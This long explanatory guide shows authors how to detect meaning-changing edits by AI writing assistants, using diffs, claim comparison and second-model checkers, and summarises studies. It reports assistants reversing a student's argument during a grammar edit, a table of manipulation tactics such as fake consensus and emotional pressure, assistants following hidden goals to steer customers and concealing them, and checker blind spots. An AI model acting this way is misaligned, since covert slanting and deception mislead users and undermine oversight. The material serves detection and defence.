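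The texts were also short. InkSync's emails were 100 to 400 words long, and the students' proposals averaged 359. An assistant could easily make 100 suggestions in a long report. At InkSync's average of 44 seconds each, checking them all would take 73 minutes, and few authors would stay focused for that long. The qualification that makes a claim accurate may also be many pages away from the sentence the assistant suggests changing.

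Faults were far more common in these experiments than they would be in ordinary use. About half of InkSync's suggestions were false, so participants soon had reason to be careful. An author who has accepted 200 harmless corrections in a row has learned to trust them, and may not look closely at the next one.

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing session. The effect might fade within days, or grow if someone uses the same assistant daily for a year.

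## How can an author compare a draft with its revision?

An author who has kept the draft can run a program that lists every word the assistant changed. The list is complete, but it makes a swapped synonym look as important as a deleted "not". To find out which changes matter, the author has to compare what the two versions claim. Language models can help, although they are much better at noticing what a revision adds than what it leaves out.

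### How a diff works

An author can use the "compare documents" command in a word processor to produce a diff, a list of the words added, deleted and replaced between two versions of a text. A common way to compute a diff is to find the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The remaining words in the draft count as deleted, and those in the revision count as added.

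Suppose an assistant changes "Traffic may have fallen" to "Traffic has fallen". The program builds a grid with the draft's words down the side and the revision's words across the top. Where matching words meet, it writes one more than the number diagonally up and to the left. Where different words meet, it copies the larger of the numbers directly above and directly to the left. Anything outside the grid counts as 0.

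| | Traffic | has | fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **may** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **have** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **fallen** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the length of the longest shared series, which here is 2 ("Traffic" and "fallen"). The program then works back through the grid to find these words, and marks "may" and "have" as deleted and "has" as added. If the draft has *m* words, the revision has *n* words and their longest shared series has *L* words, the diff marks (*m* − *L*) + (*n* − *L*) words, which here is 2 + 1 = 3.

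A diff lists every change between a draft and its revision, however subtle and whether or not anyone intended it. Applying the listed changes to the draft produces exactly the revision, so any word that isn't on the list is the same in both. A language model asked to list the changes can't guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only the text that the program compares. Some programs ignore changes in capitalization, punctuation or spacing, and a plain-text comparison leaves out images. The author also has to supply the original draft and run the comparison separately from the assistant. An assistant's summary of its changes is also generated text, and it can be wrong or incomplete.

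A diff also doesn't show which changes matter. Replacing "use" with "employ" produces two marked words, while deleting "not" produces one. Lan and colleagues point out that these programs work only on the surface of a text, so they can't recognise a paraphrase or a passage that has moved. If an assistant moves a paragraph to another page, the diff shows a deletion in one place and an addition in the other, and the author has to check whether the two paragraphs are identical.

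### Why a full rewrite makes a diff nearly useless

When an assistant rewrites a whole passage, the diff marks so much that an important change no longer stands out. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of the student essays changed between draft and revision. Their score is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, and it rises as the vocabularies diverge. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by a Claude Haiku model averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's scored above 0.7. A diff of one of those essays might leave little unmarked except scattered common words such as "the" and "of".

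Aligning the two texts by meaning makes the comparison readable. A program pairs each sentence in the draft with the most similar sentence or sentences in the revision. Many such programs use a language model to measure similarity, so they can pair sentences that share few words. In an example from Lan and colleagues, an editor turned three sentences about the Mariinsky Theatre into four by splitting the second, and the program matched the original second sentence with both halves.

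The same method works for phrases. In another example from Lan and colleagues, a word diff marks "went on to conduct" as a single deletion. Alignment by meaning shows that the editor cut "went on to" and replaced "conduct" with "performed". It also pairs "simulations" with "experiments", which the researchers describe as equivalent. Many scientists would disagree, since a simulation of a bridge is not a test of a real one. The pairing still helps because the author can see both words together and judge the change.

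Alignment lacks the diff's guarantee, because the program can pair the wrong sentences or miss a match. Unmatched sentences are worth checking first, since they may be limitations dropped from the draft or claims added in the revision.

### The reversed grammar edit

The reversed comparison in the student essay on self-driving cars shows how much the choice of method matters. During what was meant to be a grammar check, the model made these changes to two sentences:

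| Draft | Revision |
|---|---|
| "lingering tension" during the transition | "tension", in a transition that would last "until production costs are reduced" |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" |
| No condition | "until we can implement them efficiently" |

**A diff** marks 5 deleted words and 20 added ones. Of the added words, 18 belong to the two new clauses, so those clauses stand out most. The reversal comes from two much smaller changes, "perks" to "drawbacks" and "persistent cons" to "benefits", which both look like a move to more formal vocabulary. The diff doesn't mark "do not outweigh" because those words didn't change, so an author who scanned the marked words for a lost or added "not" would find nothing.

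**A similarity score** reduces the comparison to one number. ROUGE-L, a standard score, doubles the length of the longest shared series and divides it by the total number of words in both texts. The draft's clause about perks has 8 words, the revision's has 7, and they share a series of 5, so the score is 10/15, or 0.67. A faithful paraphrase, "the lasting drawbacks are at least as great as the benefits", shares only two words with the draft and scores 0.21. The revision therefore scores much higher than the paraphrase, even though it reverses the student's point and the paraphrase preserves it. A score based on embeddings would probably also be high for the reversed clause, because it has the same subject and much the same vocabulary as the draft.

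**A claim-by-claim comparison** gives the student something to act on:

| Claim in the draft | Claim in the revision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transition would cause lingering tension | The transition would cause tension | Weakened |
| None | The transition would last until production costs fall | Added |
| The perks do not outweigh the cons | The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits | Reversed |
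| America is perhaps not ready | America is not ready | Strengthened |
| None | Readiness depends on introducing the cars efficiently | Added |

The comparison also exposes a fault in the argument. The student wrote that America might not be ready because of the balance of perks and cons, but in the revision the same reason supports the opposite conclusion.

### How to compare claims

An author can make this kind of comparison by hand:

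1. Split both versions into claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. Replace pronouns with names, and keep every number, hedge, condition and source with its claim.
2. Match each claim in the draft with the claim or claims in the revision that cover the same point.
3. Test entailment from draft to revision: if everything in the draft is true, must this claim in the revision be true?
4. Test entailment from revision to draft: if everything in the revision is true, must this claim in the draft be true?
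5. List what the assistant added, lost, strengthened, weakened or reversed.

The first test finds claims that the draft doesn't support, which the author may be unable to defend. The second finds information that readers of the revision would no longer get. Together, they classify each matched pair:

| Draft entails revision? | Revision entails draft? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same meaning | "12 of the 20 clinics" → "60% of the 20 clinics" |
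| No | Yes | Strengthened | "may have fallen" → "has fallen" |
| Yes | No | Weakened | "rose from 5% to 9%" → "ended below 10%" |
| No | No | Changed or reversed | "perks do not outweigh" → "drawbacks do not outweigh" |

An author can check each claim in the revision against the draft to find additions, then check each claim in the draft against the revision to find losses. Each check should cover the whole of the other version, because the assistant may have moved a condition to another paragraph or split one claim across two sentences.

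An author needs to compare the draft and the revision in both directions. The misleading revision of the report on the clinics' booking system, for example, would fail only the second test.

The author still has to use some judgement. The student's clause and its reversal could both be true if the benefits and drawbacks were exactly equal, so a very literal checker might call them different rather than contradictory. Entailment also misses changes of emphasis, such as an added "only".

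### Can a program split the text into claims?

Comparing every claim by hand takes too long for most documents, and researchers have automated much of the work. Their programs mostly check AI answers or social media posts against sources, but comparing a draft with its revision starts with the same step.

Current models usually split text into claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented its answer, and another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

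Claims were harder to extract from tweets. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a human annotator accepted 88% of the claims that a model had attributed to tweets about US elections, and 87% of those attributed to tweets about the football World Cup. Most of the errors were claims the writer had implied or assumed but not stated. In a comparison of two drafts, such an error could look like a claim the assistant had added.

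Some errors depend on how the program divides a sentence into claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports an inspection of 50 sets of claims that smaller models had extracted from medical answers. A model had split one fact into redundant claims in 12 sets, merged several facts into one claim in 8, and invented a claim in 3. The paper judges that merging did little harm, because a checker could still verify each part. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model approved a compound claim on evidence for only part of it. If a program treated "Collisions fell by a third, although the count covers only three months" as one claim, it might approve a revision that kept only the first half.

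The instructions to the model also matter. Claims can be true but no longer represent the original, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out, if the model alters them while splitting the text. Three recent sets of instructions would have different effects on an author's comparison:

- The instructions in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tell the model to copy claims exactly, even if they seem wrong or contradictory. This suits the comparison of two drafts, because a model that tidied up the student's reversed clause would hide the error.
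- Those in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tell the model to keep negations, dates and quantities but to leave out most hedges. That may be sensible for checking facts, but the missing "perhaps" would disappear from the comparison.
- The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) has the model restore comparisons, causes and times that a sentence omits. If an assistant had cut "than in the same month last year", this step might put it back.

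An author who uses a model for this should therefore ask it to copy the wording, including hedges, and should spot-check the list against the text. The reported error rates come from other kinds of writing, and none measures how often a model drops a hedge.

### Can a program test both directions?

The best evidence on the two tests comes from medicine, where software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model could find errors in these notes by comparing them with the transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and one containing a single planted error. Some errors added or altered a fact, and others removed one.

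They first measured how often a checker gave the faulty note a worse score than the correct version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple designs, the checkers did this 79–94% of the time for added or altered facts, which the first entailment test covers, but only 50–63% of the time for missing facts, which the second covers.

The researchers told one checker to judge completeness as well as accuracy, but this did not solve the problem. The checker flagged 40% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the correct notes.

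Results were better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which is the second entailment test applied claim by claim. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and had a false-positive rate of 2.7%. A version that did everything in a single request flagged 36.9%, with a false-positive rate of 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the single request caught 58.9% of the omissions rated critical on the researchers' scale.

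Even the better version missed 63% of the notes with omissions. It did especially poorly when the note still mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. The same could happen with a report if an assistant deleted a limitation from the results section but left a vague reference to it in the conclusion.

These rates may not apply to edited drafts. A good note leaves out much of a long, conversational transcript, but a light edit should keep almost everything, so a draft is probably easier to check. The main tests also used a model with its extended reasoning switched off. Listing the draft's claims and looking for each one in the revision is still sound advice, for people as well as models, because a question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the checker nothing specific to look for.

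*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a smaller experiment, found a similar imbalance when three older open models corrected lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but restored only 10–38% of the right ones they had removed. The model that was best at restoring answers also suggested more than five unnecessary additions for every correct list. The models had no original list to compare with, so their task was harder than an author's.

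### Finding deletions with both versions in hand

Models can miss deletions even when they have both texts. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. This score combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing.

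The researchers also tried adding lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing them. The three models in that test scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The researchers suggest that removed lines are harder to detect because a language model works by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by an average of 35.7%.

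Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing. Authors are more likely to face this harder case, such as one deleted limitation in a long report, than a document with a tenth of its lines gone.

Later results are better but uneven. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), researchers had an AI agent rebuild the test and run it on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on the instructions. In the code, it found nearly all the missing lines but also listed many that weren't missing: 13 or 26 lines per example, when the true average was fewer than four.

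The model's overall score depended heavily on how the researchers organised the work. In their first full run, it was 59% or 71%, again depending on the instructions. It rose to 92% and 96% after they divided the work into smaller batches and checked that no answers were missing or out of order. An author with a long document should likewise give a model one section at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. The top scores on the benchmark website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* all belong to models from 2025.

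An ordinary diff would have solved this test almost perfectly, since the remaining lines were unchanged. A simple program can list every missing word, so there is no reason to ask a language model to do it. A model is more useful afterward, for judging whether the revision still makes a deleted point in other words. Giving it the list of deletions may help for the same reason the markers did.

### Why one score is not enough

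The available scores for how well a revision preserves a draft are unreliable, though a reliable one would save a lot of work. Laban and colleagues tested several general measures on 9,851 results, using the purpose-built scoring programs from their study of 20 edits in a row. The measures included shared wording, embeddings and a rating by GPT-5.4, from 0 to 100, of whether two documents meant the same.

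GPT-5.4 did best, with ratings that had a correlation of 0.63 to the purpose-built scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents identically. But many of those comparisons were easy, because a badly damaged document was often much shorter or longer than the original. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.47, so its ratings could account for about 22% of the variation (0.47 squared). Measures of shared wording had correlations of about 0.40, or 16% of the variation. The similar-length results matter more to authors, because a polished report is usually about as long as the draft.

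Measures based on shared wording often scored documents too low when their form had changed but their content had not. Embeddings and model ratings often gave scores that were too high to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, so they would probably also overrate a well-written report with a misleading edit.

The purpose-built scores aren't a perfect standard either, and the documents included recipes and accounts as well as prose. The results also don't show how well GPT-5.4 would compare claims one at a time. They do show that an author shouldn't accept a revision just because a tool reports that it is "95% similar" to the draft, since the other 5% could be harmless rewording or could include a reversal of the main finding.

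### A routine for authors

No study has tested the following routine as a whole. It starts with easy, reliable checks and then moves to those that need more judgement.

1. **Keep the draft.** Save a copy that the assistant can't overwrite, along with the request. Without the draft, neither a diff nor a claim comparison is possible.

2. **Ask for small, separate edits.** Request one kind of change at a time, such as grammar, and work through a long document in sections. If possible, use a tool that shows each change for approval, as InkSync did. There is some support for this from Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, who built an assistant that pauses after each important step. In a study with 16 people, users caught errors that they would have missed in a final review. People in an earlier trial had found very small steps tedious,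 so the assistant grouped minor operations together. An author can similarly approve spelling corrections as a batch and look at changes to claims one by one.

3. **Run a diff and check the words that carry the most meaning.** Start with numbers, negations, hedges, names and citations. When the words around a "not" have changed, reread the whole sentence even if the "not" is still there. If the diff marks nearly everything, search both versions for figures and for words such as "may", "only" and "except". If the job was only a grammar check, it is usually quicker to reject the rewrite and ask again.

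4. **Go through the deletions.** Read each one in the draft, where its context is intact, and find where the revision makes the same point. If the point is gone, decide whether a reader would miss it. This step needs the most patience, since models are least reliable here.

5. **Compare the overall conclusion and the main reason for it.** Write down in one sentence what the revision concludes and why, then compare it with the draft or with a note made before using the assistant. For an important document, also compare the claims in the summary, the conclusions and any recommendations in both directions.

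The last step should include the reason because a revision can keep a conclusion while removing the argument for it. The student's essay still concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars, but its argument now supported the other side, which a student who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

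## Can another AI model find the manipulation?

An author who distrusts an assistant can ask a second AI model to look for problems in the text. That request combines two tasks: finding false or missing statements, and recognising that someone has shaped the text to steer its reader.

The best systems find about 70% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. They are less reliable at recognising manipulation, especially when their instructions don't specify which kind to look for. If manipulation is rare, most of their warnings will be false alarms.

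### Finding planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. His first set of errors was too easy to find, so he made a harder one, partly by deleting text. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The systems saw only the altered papers, like an editor who has the revision but not the draft.

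The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one of these, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only favourable results. AbsenceBench showed that models struggle to find deletions even when they have both the original and the edited text, and here they had only the edited text.

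Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably correct, because the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked. Litvak also used a model to determine which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar result with papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. It used GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper in a single pass, it found 59.8%.

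That system found 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small edits to formulas and numbers, such as a flipped sign. An author who has the draft can find such edits with an ordinary diff.

Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview online. Users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. An AI model sorted the disliked comments and classified 39% of them as describing a problem that didn't exist. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures can't show how often the tool is wrong.

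Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having systems review clean copies of their 30 papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. That figure is a share of flags, not of clean items, so it isn't a false-positive rate as defined in the opening section. It is low partly because real papers contain many genuine faults. A checker looking for something rarer would have fewer chances to flag something correctly.

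### What a second model adds

Pooling the results of several models finds more errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, six models together found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 percentage points more than the best single model. Running the same model again is less useful. Litvak had the general-purpose models review each paper three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

A weaker system can complement the best model better than a stronger one does. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 of Litvak's errors, but it found more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

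*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker partner, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Adding a third model to the mixed pair raised the total only from 57% to 58%.

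The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. The scoring program looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, but two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings.

A second model probably helps most when it is about as capable as the first and works differently. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a system that had to open the cited papers with one that could write and run code to check figures. The first was best at finding citation errors, and the second was best at finding numerical errors. For both kinds of error, the two systems found the same errors no more often than chance would predict.

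Song suggests that models from different companies miss different things because they learned from different texts, are good at different tasks, and have different gaps in their knowledge. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. Gaps in knowledge also cause false alarms. In a rough keyword search, they accounted for 9% of the outside models' false alarms, and most of these were complaints that a tool or feature did not exist.

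An author who pools several reviews will also get every false alarm in them. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how quickly false alarms build up with each added review.

### Ten ways to steer a reader

Fact-checking can miss manipulation, because a text can steer its reader without making a false statement. Srivastav and colleagues tested whether models could recognise ten categories of "hidden intention" in chatbots' answers. The table lists these categories, with invented examples of how each might appear in a suggestion for the cycle-lane report.

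| Category | What the model does | Possible suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Avoids any claim that someone could check | "Many factors could affect traffic." |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise, or uses jargon or fake citations | "Transport science confirms that the lane works." |
| Safetyism | Steers users away from legitimate subjects | Cut the collision figures as "too sensitive" |
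| Simulated consensus signalling | Invents agreement | "Most people now accept the lane." |
| Unsafe coding practices | Offers insecure or outdated code | None, as the report contains no code |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes a product without disclosing an interest | "The contractor's premium surface would last longer." |
| Political manipulation | Favours one side and plays down the other | "Only a few opponents still complain." |
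| Selective personalisation bias | Flatters users or repeats their beliefs | "You're right that the lane is a success." |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, guilt or urgency | "Every week of delay puts children at risk." |
| Disinformation and bias | States false or skewed information confidently | "Traffic has halved," when it fell by a tenth |

The researchers built the test set by instructing two small open models to slant their answers when a chosen topic or context came up. They used 4,000 questions, 400 for each category, and half of the 4,000 triggered the slant. Three people checked a sample of the answers to confirm that the slant appeared only when it should.

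Other models then acted as judges in three versions of the test. The researchers told the judge which category to look for in the first, gave it the definitions of all ten categories in the second, and asked only whether the answer contained any manipulation in the third, which was the hardest. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate followed by the miss rate.

| Judge | Told the category | Given all ten definitions | Given no categories |
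|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10%, 12% | 29%, 9% | 19%, 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11%, 18% | 21%, 18% | 10%, 27% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10%, 22% | 13%, 33% | 3%, 52% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8%, 15% | Not tested | 4%, 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15%, 7% | Not tested | 66%, 2% |

When the judges weren't given the category, they made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all the manipulated answers but also flagged two-thirds of the clean ones, while o3 flagged few clean answers but missed half of the manipulated ones. GPT-5.4, the newest model, flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulated ones.

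Giving the judges all ten definitions helped less than giving them the right category. With the full list, GPT-4.1 missed less manipulation than with no list, but it flagged 29% of clean answers.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The researchers gave each answer at most one label, so a judge could be marked wrong for detecting a different kind of manipulation. The misses are more clearly mistakes. The researchers read the written reasoning of another judge, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

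### How many warnings would be right?

Half of the answers in this test were manipulated. A real assistant would probably manipulate a far smaller share, and how useful a warning is depends heavily on that share.

If GPT-5.4 checks 1,000 suggestions with no categories and 1% are manipulated, there are 10 manipulated suggestions and 990 clean ones. It catches 10 × 0.73, or about 7, of the manipulated suggestions and wrongly flags 990 × 0.10, or 99, of the clean ones. About 7 of its 106 flags are correct, so its precision, which is correct flags divided by all flags, is about 7%.

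GPT-4.1 would catch 8 and wrongly flag 188, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. At 50% prevalence, both models look much better:

| Prevalence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | 45% | 32% |
| 1% | 7% | 4% |

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones shows what would improve these figures. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*:

correct flags / false flags = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *m*) / *f*]

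The first bracket is the odds that a suggestion is manipulated before anyone checks it. At 1% prevalence, those odds are 1 to 99. The second bracket is the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. For GPT-5.4, it is 0.73/0.10, or 7.3.

Catching more manipulation would barely make the flags more reliable. If a checker caught every manipulated suggestion but kept GPT-5.4's 10% false-positive rate, a flag would raise the odds of manipulation by a factor of 10, and only 9% of flags would be correct. For half of GPT-5.4's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

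These calculations assume that the error rates would be the same for edits, which nobody has tested. The judges in this study read whole chat answers, each with one overt manipulation. A manipulated edit might only delete the word "may", which would probably be harder to recognise. But an author can also show the checker the original draft, while these judges had nothing to compare the answers with.

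### Tests with newer assistants

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger test of assistants with a hidden aim, using customer-service chats. The company running such an assistant can give it a goal that customers don't see. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

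The researchers collected about 620,000 replies from 15 models. Fourteen of the models promoted the company's choice when told to, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most about 2% of its replies.

They then tested whether a checker could tell replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Half of the replies were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with no training for the task, were each right about 62% of the time. Both are lighter models, so stronger ones might do better.

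A much smaller language model that the researchers trained on thousands of labelled examples reached 79%, or 83% when it could also read the customer's message. The message matters because the same sentence can be exploitative for one customer and harmless for another. When the researchers chose replies of this kind, a detector that saw only the reply did no better than guessing, while one that also saw the message was right 96% of the time.

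Training worked less well for unfamiliar tactics. The researchers trained detectors on three kinds of vulnerability, such as anxiety or lack of money, and tested them on a fourth. Given one exploitative reply and one ordinary reply, both chosen at random, the detectors rated the exploitative one higher 73% of the time. Detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four kinds did so 84% of the time. A company could train a detector for an assistant's known tactics, but it would probably be worse at finding new ones.

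The researchers also tested whether a checker could tell when a hidden goal was behind a recommendation, since models sometimes promote an option without one. This resembles the second condition for covert manipulation, that a slant serves someone else's aim. When the assistant was instructed to conceal its goal, detectors trained only on openly pursued goals did little better than chance. Given random pairs of replies, they picked the right one 61% of the time for the open models and 53% for the commercial ones. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

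Adding examples of concealed goals to the training raised the figure for commercial models to 84%. An outside checker would rarely have such examples from the assistant it was checking, though it could generate similar ones with open models. Jiang and colleagues studied replies to invented customers choosing between two options, so their figures may not apply to edits either.

### Could the checker share the assistant's slant?

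A checker can't be relied on to notice a slant it shares, so its usefulness depends on where the slant comes from. If the company behind a writing product put the slant in the standing instructions, a copy of the same model without those instructions may recognise it. If the slant comes from the model's training, every copy is likely to have it. If it comes from patterns in training text that all the developers used, another company's model may have it too.

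Research on AI judges offers some indirect evidence. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models judging medical answers ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to prevent it.

Some of that preference may come from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story requirements instead of prose, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the models didn't know who had chosen each set, they didn't favour their own. They scored sets higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as someone else's, even if the labels were false. It is therefore better for an author not to tell a checker that the text is its own.

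Self-preference can also be hard to separate from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that a simple comparison can make a model look biased when it prefers its own answer because that answer is better. These studies also didn't test whether models overlook a slant, which is different from preferring their own answers.

**A model from another company** should help most against a slant that one company introduced deliberately, because a rival has no reason to train the same preference into its own model. It helps less with mistakes that models share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

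The researchers express this as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Pairs of models from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from the same company.

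Pooling models still helps because a second model can find an error that the first one missed, but two models that agree provide less confirmation than they seem to.

The difference can be large when manipulation is rare. Suppose GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3 check the same suggestions with the rates in the table for judges given no categories, and the author looks only at suggestions that both flag. At 1% prevalence, about 53% of these would be manipulated if the two models made errors independently. If they raised false alarms together 7.7 times as often as independent models would, the figure would be about 13%, the same as for Mistral Medium 3 alone. The 7.7 comes from a different task, so this example only illustrates how much shared errors could matter.

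Adding less capable models to a group can make its errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies by themselves.

**Access to the draft** matters more than the choice of model, judging by *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). In that study, three AI judges checked claims with and without the source material. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The score averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%.

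In one example, an assistant answered that the passages provided did not include the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer approved it three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price range in the first passage and flagged the answer.

For an edited text, the draft serves as the source. The author needs to supply the right section, but not necessarily the whole document. In these experiments, the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful as all of it, while a plausible but wrong document greatly increased false alarms.

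An author should also be careful about sending a checker's complaints straight back to the assistant. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the original instructions. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without passing on any complaints, the share rose to 87%.

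**Narrow questions** help because the checker doesn't have to work out what manipulation might look like. Alharbi found that one sentence asking models to verify a paper's claims raised the share of planted errors they caught from 12% to 22%. These were older models, and they still missed most of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tried a prompt of about 470 words that named four kinds of error to look for. Compared with a general request for a review, it raised detection by 8 to 16 percentage points in astrophysics papers and 12 to 38 points in machine-learning papers. But in astrophysics, the share of flags that were false also rose, from 1–9% to 17–27%.

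The council officer could ask, "Does the revision still include the statement that the survey can't show whether the lane improved health?" A model with both versions can check for that statement without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead. A general question such as "Is this text manipulative?" doesn't tell the checker what to look for, which was also the situation of Srivastav and colleagues' judges when they had no categories.

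Asking more narrow questions produces more false alarms. Suppose a checker answers ten questions about each suggestion, and on each question it wrongly answers yes for 10% of clean suggestions. If these errors are independent, it will flag about 65% of clean suggestions at least once. The officer should therefore ask only about the few claims that matter most, such as those in the summary and recommendations.

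Requiring the checker to cite evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required the checker to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.4 to 2.9 per correct answer. The improvement is modest, but a complaint that quotes both the draft and the revision is also much quicker to dismiss if it is wrong.

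## How can a slant be shown across many edits?

Suppose a council uses an assistant to edit reports about two invented road-surfacing companies, Alder and Brook. In one report, the assistant changes "Alder's surface may last 20 years" to "should last 20 years". In another, it keeps the "may" in the same claim about Brook and adds "according to the company". An editor could defend either change, since the first is more direct and the second names a source. The slant becomes visible only if the assistant keeps strengthening claims about Alder and qualifying claims about Brook.

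In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the techniques they study in political answers "individually defensible" and say that the broader bias is detectable only in aggregate. In one of their examples, a model can correctly state the same facts in either order, writing that a speech was well received although it included controversial claims, or that it included controversial claims although it was well received.

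A single author rarely has enough material to find such a pattern. Most authors argue only one side of a question, so they don't see how the assistant would edit the other. A publisher or employer has many documents, people who can score them, and the same version of the product as its writers. Outside auditors can run the same test, but they may have only the public version, whose standing instructions may differ from those in a particular customer's version.

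### The paired test

A paired test gives an assistant two drafts that differ only in which side they favour, and compares how it treats them. The council could run one like this:

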